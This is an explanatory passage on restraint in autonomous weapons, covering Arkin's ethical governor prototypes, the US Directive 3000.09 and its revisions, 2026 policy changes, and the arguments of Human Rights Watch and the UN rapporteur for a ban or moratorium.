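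1. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire. It may try to get a better look.
2. If λ is high enough, the governor checks every active prohibition. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack, and the governor reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. If no prohibition applies, the governor looks for an obligation. Without one, the robot holds fire and carries on with its mission.
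4. If an obligation exists, the governor searches for a way to attack that keeps the harm to civilians within the permitted limit. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

Under the third step, Arkin's robot can attack only if an instruction covers that kind of target, whereas soldiers may often shoot at a lawful target without an order that specifically requires it. This rules out legal attacks that nobody asked for. But once an obligation applies and a proportionate attack is available, the robot fires unless a person stops it, even where a soldier might have let the enemy go by.

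The last step is meant to follow Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid wanting them. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points to find the one that does the least damage. It moves to a less effective weapon only if the first one would break a prohibition or do too much harm. In the prototype, the limit on harm depended on a military necessity score from 1 to 5. The robot could cause no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, and even a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstrations. In a real weapon, whoever assigned the score would be making much of the proportionality judgment in advance, perhaps before anyone had seen the target.

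### An invented example

Suppose an armed drone is patrolling a valley. Its orders oblige it to attack enemy rocket launchers that are preparing to fire, and its commander has set τ at 0.90. The drone's cameras detect a lorry with something long on its back, and the controller proposes a strike.

At first a tarpaulin covers the load, which might be rocket rails or drainage pipes, and λ is 0.70. That is below τ, so the governor blocks the strike without considering anything else. The drone can circle to see the lorry from another side.

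The driver pulls off the tarpaulin and λ rises to 0.96, but the lorry is now parked against the wall of an old mosque. Because the drone has identified its target, the governor goes on to check the prohibitions. The one on cultural landmarks applies, so the governor blocks the strike and tells the commander which prohibition it applied.

The lorry then drives out onto an empty road with its rails lowered. The launcher is still a lawful target, λ is still 0.96, and no prohibition applies. But the orders cover only launchers that are preparing to fire, so the drone has no obligation to attack and holds fire.

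Finally, the crew stops in a field and raises the rails, so the obligation now applies as well. A shepherd is standing 200 metres to the north, so the governor searches for a release point that keeps him outside the area where the bomb could kill. It finds one and permits the strike.

Suppose the lorry was actually a drilling rig whose crew had come to dig a well. The governor never examines the target independently, so if the perception software still gives the rig a λ of 0.96 as a launcher, the governor will permit the last strike for the same reasons.

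### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's program for planning and simulating robot missions. They set the controller of a simulated drone to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allowed it to attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. Arkin's team based the scenario on a 2006 incident in which American forces saw Taliban gathered at a funeral and decided not to bomb them. The software reproduced a decision that people had already made correctly, so the scenario is weak support for the claim that robots would do better.

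In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building. Because the convoy's necessity score allowed limited collateral damage, the governor selected a point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

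The drone was also carrying four Hellfire missiles. By the prototype's invented weapon statistics, a Hellfire endangered non-combatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, so a missile would probably have spared the taxi. But each missile had only a 20% chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. If the chances were independent, firing all four would have destroyed the convoy about 59% of the time. Walzer's principle might well favour the missiles, or waiting until the convoy moved. The program didn't consider the missiles because it had already found an acceptable way to use the bomb.

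Both simulations assumed that the drone had correctly identified the enemy before the governor acted, so they showed that the program could apply its rules to accurate information. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification was then beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed that machines would eventually exceed human performance. Critics such as Noel Sharkey saw target identification as the central problem, and the governor did not solve it.

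In one respect the design was still more cautious than the kill boxes that Lin and colleagues had suggested as a stopgap. Arkin's team coded each zone's boundaries as a constraint, so a target had to be inside the zone, and the robot also had to identify it rather than treat everyone there as a target.

### When the robot gets it wrong

Arkin expected mistakes, and another component, the ethical adaptor, was meant to limit how often a robot could repeat them. After each strike, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the result is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin's team called guilt, though they stressed that the robot feels nothing. Criticism from operators also raises the total.

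The amount added to the total is *a*(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of the harm done. This sum counts dead or injured civilians and friendly troops, with extra weight for civilian casualties and damage to buildings beyond what the mission allowed. The threshold θ is set for each robot. The factor *a*, between 0 and 1, is lower for more important missions. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum it switches off all of them, and the robot can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

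The factor *a* is hard to defend. If β − θ is 40, the adaptor adds 30 points on a moderately important mission, where *a* is 0.75, but only 10 on a vital one, where *a* is 0.25. The robot on the vital mission therefore keeps its bombs for longer after the same error. Military importance may justify accepting more civilian harm that a commander foresaw, but it doesn't make a robot's faulty predictions more reliable.

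In the demonstration, a simulated helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties. Ground troops then reported two dead civilians, and the helicopter detected serious damage to a nearby building. Arkin told the Army that the demonstration had shown the method's value for changing a robot's behaviour. The demonstration also shows how much the adaptor depends on people to report civilian deaths. If a robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will record a dead fighter, and its guilt level will not rise unless somebody on the ground discovers the mistake and reports it.

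### Making someone sign for it

The operator uses the remaining component, the responsibility advisor, before the robot leaves. It was Arkin's reply to Robert Sparrow's objection about responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that takes the operator through five steps. It checks the operator's identity and training, then offers a choice of missions that a superior has approved. Next it displays each obligation to use lethal force, with news reports of relevant past cases, and the operator must accept the obligations one at a time. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types a name to accept responsibility for the mission.

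To test the prototype, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user in two missions. One re-created the Taliban funeral. The other followed a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one still alive. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both missions. This feasibility experiment, as Arkin and colleagues called it, checked that the software worked. They planned to find out whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely than people who did not, but Arkin's final report to the Army, a few months later, contained no such result. A tired operator might tick a box to accept the rules without reading them, as most people have done with terms and conditions.

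The same paper took up the question that Lin and colleagues had left open, of whether an officer should be able to overrule a robot that refuses to attack. Arkin and colleagues answered differently depending on the direction of the override:

| Governor's answer | Operator's wish | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Hold fire | One operator, with immediate effect |
| Hold fire | Fire | Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, after reviewing each rule they would break |

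An override in favour of firing would also automatically notify military lawyers and international authorities. From then on the robot would count as an extension of the people who gave the order, and they would bear full responsibility. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using this override, and thought it might be wise to leave it out so that the system could err only by not firing. They kept it as an option because Walzer had allowed that a leader facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and carry the guilt.

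This arrangement is much more specific than anything in the Cal Poly report. It makes an attack easy to stop and hard to carry out against the software's advice, and it leaves a record. The drawback is that soldiers like the trapped patrol would have to wait while two people work through a list of warnings.

### What people thought of killer robots

Arkin's other task for the Army was the opinion survey. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) asked people online about the use of force by human soldiers, robots under a soldier's direct control, and autonomous robots that make their own decisions about lethal force. They received 517 responses and used 430. Of these respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some people in more than one group. The other 116 were counted as the general public.

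The sample was far from representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited volunteers through robotics conferences and newsletters, internet groups and press articles. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. Only 11% of respondents were women, and the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. Many of those who quit the survey did so when they reached the questions about where soldiers and robots should be used, and Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. The robots were therefore probably less acceptable to the public than to the respondents.

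Even in this friendly sample, support was lower for uses that gave people less control over the robot. The figures below are the percentages of all respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that each use was acceptable.

| Use | Soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across six roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
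| Average across situations that involve taking life | 68 | 56 | 33 |
| Covert operations on home territory | 58 | 46 | 22 |

The six roles also included sentry duty, guarding prisoners, hostage rescue and direct combat. Respondents were told that autonomous robots in these roles would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. Many were still opposed, so either they did not believe that a robot would follow the rules or they had an objection besides rule-breaking, which even a perfect governor would not have resolved.

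Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and only 2% would accept lower ones. A robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, according to 59% of respondents overall and 49% of policymakers. Danger to civilians was a significant concern for 67%, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit. Most respondents (69%) shared Peter Asaro's worry that robots would make wars easier to start. Almost half favoured guilt in a military robot, but the question was about emotions, which the adaptor does not have.

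If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% of respondents would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71% the robot's designer and 58% politicians, while 41% would blame the robot itself. Arkin's advisor was supposed to establish responsibility by having an operator sign for the mission, but these answers suggest that one signature would not have settled who was to blame.

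### What became of the design

When the Army contract ended in 2009, Arkin had working prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, but had demonstrated them only in simulation. He described the results as very preliminary and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. His list of unsolved problems included telling combatants from non-combatants and turning treaties into rules a machine can apply in real time.

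Arkin later defended the idea at United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. In their later paper, Arkin and colleagues also suggested using the governor and the adaptor outside war, in robots that help in homes or care for patients. The laboratory then adapted the governor for a robot that would mediate between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The worst outcome of a wrong decision there is much less severe than in war.

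In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Those measures could help testers find out whether a governor works, which Arkin's simulations could not show, but ASIMOV does not aim to build one.

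## Restraint by procedure: human judgment and senior review in defence policy

Arkin's governor would block an unlawful attack in the last seconds before the weapon fires. Defence ministries have mostly relied on earlier human decisions about which weapons to buy, how to test them, where to send them and whom to train. The United States set out this approach in Directive 3000.09, a standing order on autonomy in weapons that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and the White House ordered another revision in June 2026.

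### The case for institutions

Whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on where and when it takes place. A gun that fires at anything fast and low makes sense on a warship in mid-ocean but would be dangerous beside an airport. The officer who switches the gun on knows where it is, which its designers could not have known. To catch mistakes before a battle, armed forces also have lawyers review new weapons, testers try to make them fail, and instructors decide who is fit to operate them. If perception software mistakes a drilling rig for a rocket launcher, Arkin's governor will allow the strike, but testing the software on drilling rigs beforehand might have kept it out of service.

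People can also be held accountable for their decisions. A commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians can lose the command or face a court martial. Such punishment can deter other commanders in a way that it cannot deter a machine. Surveys that Warner and colleagues ran before and after ethics training in Iraq suggest that soldiers' conduct also responds to instruction.

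The best-known academic statement of this view is *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), a Hoover Institution paper by the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. They expected designers to hand functions over to software one at a time. A treaty would have to draw the line at one of these steps, and states would then argue about which side each weapon fell on. Anderson and Waxman also doubted that the states most likely to misuse such weapons would obey a ban. They objected to a ban on moral grounds too, because more civilians could die under it if machines turned out to attack more accurately than soldiers.

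But they did want the United States to develop standards for its own weapons under the existing laws of war, and to be open enough about them that allies, and eventually other states, could adopt the same practices.

The argument about small steps works well against a ban on autonomy in general, but less well against a narrower rule, such as one against weapons that select people as targets, because the difference between a person and a missile stays clear as software improves. The moral argument depends on the same forecast about future machines as Arkin's case.

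Lucas, an ethics professor at the Naval Postgraduate School and the Naval Academy, took a similar view in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013). He thought the search for a moral robot was a distraction. A military robot had to be safe and reliable, with programming that conformed to the law and the rules of engagement, and had to do at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. He argued that engineers who could not meet that standard should stop until they could. Lin and colleagues set a similar condition for deployment, though Lucas saw no need for their virtuous robot.

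Lucas's leading precept was that a lawful mission does not become unlawful merely because "demonstrably reliable software" has replaced the pilot. The difficulty is mostly in demonstrating that reliability, since somebody has to run the demonstration and decide when it is good enough. Lucas preferred soft law, in which the people who build and use a technology write down best practice and revise it as they learn. He called proposals for a ban premature and expected the states with the least regard for international law to ignore one. A machine cannot commit a war crime, but existing law can be used to hold people responsible if they are reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using it. The law does not cover a case in which everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

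### What the human judgment standard requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps that standard word for word.

The directive's call for human judgment does not mean that a person must approve each attack, though many people have read it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a term that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, for example by deciding that a munition may search a particular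 stretch of desert for the next half hour. The 2023 text makes this clearer than the original did, because reviewers must look for human judgment in how the force will plan for the weapon as well as in how it will use it.

Neither version specifies how much judgment is appropriate, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained. Leaving the level open makes sense because a single level would be too strict for some weapons or too lax for others. The crew of a Phalanx has seconds and is shooting at missiles, while a drone crew tracking a lorry may have hours and may be looking at a family. But an open level also lets a programme manager describe almost any arrangement as appropriate, so what the standard means in practice depends mostly on the design features that accompany it.

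The most important of these is a limit on each attack. In 2012 the Pentagon required weapons to complete an engagement within a time consistent with what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 version added geographic area and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a munition to hunt for tanks in one valley for forty minutes. If it finds none in that time, it must stop unless its operator approves a longer search or a move into the next valley. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it must stop because it cannot receive that approval.

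This restrains the weapon whether or not it can recognise a civilian. But the limits are whatever the commander intends, and the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intended the munition to search a whole province for a week would satisfy the wording, though a reviewer might well object.

The weapon's controls must also show a trained operator the system's status and how to switch its functions on and off. Since 2023 they have also had to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself, and the people responsible have had to be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. Whether a supervisor can use these controls in time depends on human attention as well as good design.

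The 2023 revision made some of the language more cautious. Testing and training were originally meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but are now meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will, which more accurately reflects what testing can establish. The Department of Defense also explained that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, but the explanation includes no figure for what is acceptable and no comparison with the errors soldiers make.

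### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when a force puts it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

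Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the Department of Defense defined that narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, and a model of tank does not. The rules sort some invented examples as follows:

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
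| A pilot selects one tank and fires a missile that homes in on it | No | An operator chose the target |
| A munition searches a valley for any tank of a certain model | Yes | The munition picks tanks that no operator has selected |
| A gun at a base shoots down a barrage of rockets while a soldier supervises | No | It defends people on the base against objects |
| The same gun fires at anyone who climbs the fence | Yes | The exemption for defensive weapons excludes human targets |
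| A vehicle picks out an enemy radar and jams it | No | Jamming is neither lethal nor physical force |

The directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers to the target.

Under the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, the Phalanx needs no senior review when it protects a crewed ship. The 2012 version exempted such weapons only when they defended crewed vehicles or installations with people in them. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard, and some networked defences that are not at the installation they protect. Saving a drone boat is a weaker reason to fire automatically than saving a crew. The revised exemptions still cover only attacks on objects, but an approaching object may have people in it.

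The Department of Defense's 2023 text drops an explicit design requirement about lost radio links. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle had to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if communications failed. The 2023 version still exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but not if they have a mode in which their owners intend them to act autonomously, so a drone built to choose its own target when its link fails would still need that review.

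Whether the Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous depends a good deal on intention. A missile that could lock on to the wrong tank still qualifies if operators rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen tanks are in view when its seeker switches on. This is sensible for weapons that armies have used for decades, but the classification holds only while people follow the procedures. The directive therefore forbids commanders to modify or use a weapon outside its exemption without new approval. A weapon that has already passed review must be reviewed again if its software, mission, environment, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

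### What the reviewers must find

The officials have to verify seven points at each stage. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably made it possible |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within its limits, or stop, or ask | No separate finding |
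| Bystanders | The design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | No separate finding |
| Failure | The design addresses the likelihood and effects of failures | Safety features are in place, and a monitoring regime will pick up changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
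| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

Before fielding, the officials must also find that operators and commanders have adequate training and understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy. If the weapon contains AI, they check it against the Pentagon's ethical principles at both stages.

Risk to bystanders was belatedly added to the list in 2023. Oddly, officials have to consider it separately only while the weapon is still a design. The general policy applies the limits on time and area throughout a weapon's life, and the final legal review has to cover the duty to spare civilians. But the three people who approve the finished weapon do not have to certify separately that, in trials, it stayed within its limits or spared bystanders.

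When there is an urgent military need, a reviewing official may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review, in which officials collectively examine testing, failure and human judgment. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version's waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to have every autonomous weapon reviewed for compliance with the law of war. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and requires no public notice of one.

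It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used this procedure. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official told a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons.

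Nobody had used the directive's senior review process in nearly seven years. Supporters of the directive could count this as a success, since the prospect of a slow and embarrassing review may have led programme managers to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets. CSIS called the process "incredibly rigorous", which would help to explain why managers might avoid it. But with no weapons to review, senior officials had also had no chance to show that they would reject a bad one. The public record does not settle which interpretation is closer to the truth.

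### What the advisory boards recommended

Several boards of outside experts have advised on the policy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) told the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by numbered levels of autonomy, because the ranking focused attention on the machine rather than on how people and machines divide the work. The directive appeared four months later without such levels, and it classifies weapons by who selects the target. The same board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster and identified trust as one of the main obstacles. It recommended new ways to test software that learns, so that testing would continue after a system entered service. The 2023 directive includes some of this, requiring data collection after initial testing and monitoring for changes that call for more tests.

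The Defense Innovation Board, which draws many of its members from technology companies, proposed five ethical principles for military AI in October 2019: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted all five in February 2020, and the revised directive applies them to weapons. "Governable" is the closest to restraint. It requires more than a kill switch, because the system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. The board's version also mentioned unintended escalation and allowed either a person or an automatic mechanism to switch the system off, but the Pentagon's shorter wording omits both details.

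The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, concluded in its final report of March 2021 that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and lawful. It opposed a global ban on them and wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The government made a similar commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

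In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It asked about six tenets from a 2021 memo that had grown out of the ethical principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. In 2023 the Pentagon had authorised ten posts for the office that helps teach the tenets, but by February 2026 it had filled three and was unlikely to fill the rest.

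The survey shows how far a policy that depends on staff can weaken without anyone repealing it. It does not show that the Pentagon broke its rules on autonomous weapons, because the sample was tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and several were tools for surveillance or decision-making.

### The British note of 2011

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Britain's Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems, which follow set rules and produce predictable results, from autonomous ones, which can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action as a person might. No existing weapon was autonomous by that definition, and the ministry wrote that it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of weapon command and control.

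So high a threshold makes the promise easy to keep. A munition that searches for radars and dives on one that nobody selected is autonomous under the American directive but only automated under the British note, because it doesn't understand human intent. Two governments could therefore own the same weapon and disagree about whether it is autonomous. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

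The note was nevertheless more candid than most ministry papers. It acknowledged that only a small technical step separates an aircraft that finds and reports a target from one that fires based on its own sensors. It also raised the concern that making war less horrific might make it more likely, as Asaro had argued about robots. New doctrine replaced the note in 2017 but kept its demanding definition. In 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons pressed the government to adopt a more workable one.

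### The changes of 2026

The targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring has been in force since April 2026, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a passage that goes further, saying the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It states a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any.

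This doctrine tells staffs how to choose and strike targets. It does not cancel Directive 3000.09, and a weapon that selected its own targets would still have to pass senior review. But it does show the eventual outcome that military planners expect. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot compare the full old and new texts, which is hard to reconcile with the openness that Anderson and Waxman wanted.

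On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

Analysts disagreed about what the update should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover both the drones themselves and the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones as a force. Otherwise, the most important decision could be made in software that the directive does not cover. Tan (2026) favoured updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

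Bondar and Mande have identified a real risk. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a supplier could say that its targeting program is only software. A program that sends drones to attack targets no person has selected should count as part of the weapon. A program whose suggestions an officer accepts or rejects is different, for the reason Horowitz and Kahn gave, though its faults can also get civilians killed. The directive is already based on what a weapon does rather than its shape, so a sentence or two might close the gap.

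In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law, which would make the policy harder to change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the standard of appropriate human judgment but define it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

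The text largely follows a Democratic bill, which the Republican majority included in its draft. It does not ban the technology, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The register may be the most useful part, because reviewers can learn more from near misses involving other weapons than from a general assurance that a weapon is reliable. The draft is not binding until both houses pass it and the president signs it.

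The same draft would create a command for robots and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explained that the president can create a command under existing law, though its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The House bill had no matching provision. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that it was doubtful the final defence bill would support the command.

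The Pentagon is going ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command anyway. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee for commander. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. They described the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

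A single command could make restraint easier by training operators to one standard and spreading lessons from accidents. However, the Senate's version would also give the command authority over operational testing, so an organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would help decide whether they were ready.

A supplier has also tried to limit military autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would not drop its restrictions on their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded its products from defence contracts as a supply chain risk. A federal court in California held in August that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under one statute, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under another. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*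 (2026) quoted the majority's finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explained that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that this statute, unlike the one in the California case, does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The appeals court's ruling did not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful, but while it stands, the Pentagon can respond to a supplier's limits on use by excluding its products from defence contracts.

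### If a policy can be rewritten

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic both objected that senior officials can waive the directive's main safeguard. The broader worry is that the people who wrote the policy also want the weapons and can rewrite the policy. An administration can loosen an exemption or speed up a review without a vote in Congress. In September 2026, for example, Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes further rules under which anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

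Some of that is defensible, because a base under drone attack is in danger every day it waits, the targets are mostly machines, and the memo did not change the rules on operational use. But if the same approach spread to weapons that attack people, reviewers could find it much harder to refuse, even if they kept all their current formal powers.

Defenders of policy reply that the ability to change it is also a strength. The 2012 directive required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years. By 2023 the Pentagon had added geographic limits, a finding on risks to bystanders and duties to monitor weapons in service, without waiting for other governments to agree. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. But the Pentagon also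 used this flexibility to widen the exemptions in the same revision.

The stronger part of the reply is that a directive can be enforced. It applies to named officials, whose superiors can withhold money, send a weapon back for more tests or remove a commander. Congress can also ask questions, and the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive. A treaty gives no one comparable control over a programme office or a brigade. Any state that joined one would still need something like Directive 3000.09 to turn its promises into orders, tests and training.

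That is a good argument for having the procedures under any legal regime, but a weaker one against a treaty or a statute, which would govern what happens when senior officials want an exception. If the Senate committee's rules became law, a future defense secretary who wanted weaker ones would have to ask Congress.

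## The case for legally required human control and for prohibitions

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, two days before Ashton Carter signed the American directive. They wanted a rule that no defence official could waive, so they asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty while such weapons were still mostly plans. Many supporters of binding law now start from what people must know and be able to do when they use an autonomous weapon, and would ban only the weapons that make this impossible.

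### The answer to Arkin's governor

When it announced the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) described fully autonomous weapons as future machines that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. The report's definition also included weapons with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too slight to matter. A sentry gun that gives its operator half a second to object would therefore fall under the ban, even though the operator could in theory stop it.

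Critics mainly argued that these weapons would lack human qualities that protect civilians. Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person charging and two people with weapons. Compassion can also stop soldiers from killing when their orders would allow it. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on crowds of their own citizens, but a ruler with obedient robots would not face such refusals.

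Human Rights Watch and the clinic also examined Arkin's governor and were not persuaded. They argued that judging proportionality requires more than comparing quantities, and that programmers cannot foresee every situation in which a commander must ask whether the harm would be excessive. Arkin's prototype supports their argument, because it left much of that judgment to whoever scored the target's military necessity.

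The argument from emotion is weaker. Pity stops some killings but anger causes others, and Human Rights Watch had no figures to show which effect is larger. The argument about rulers is stronger because it doesn't depend on which effect is larger overall. A government that wants to shoot protesters would leave the governor out of its robots. It might also ignore a treaty, though a treaty could make the weapons harder to buy.

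The report also warned that nobody might answer for the harm these weapons did, which would weaken the law's power to deter.

### A request for a pause

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked for a moratorium rather than a ban. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called on each state to stop testing, making, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on a framework for them. He presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes this as the first time states discussed the subject in an international forum. In the UN human rights office's press release, *UN human rights expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* (OHCHR, 2013), he asked for time for "serious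 and meaningful international engagement" before machines have the power to kill.

Heyns agreed with Arkin that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that they would not torture or rape unless somebody programmed them to. He still wanted the pause, because armies find it hard to give up weapons they have already bought. He thought governments should decide whether these weapons ought to exist before armies buy them.

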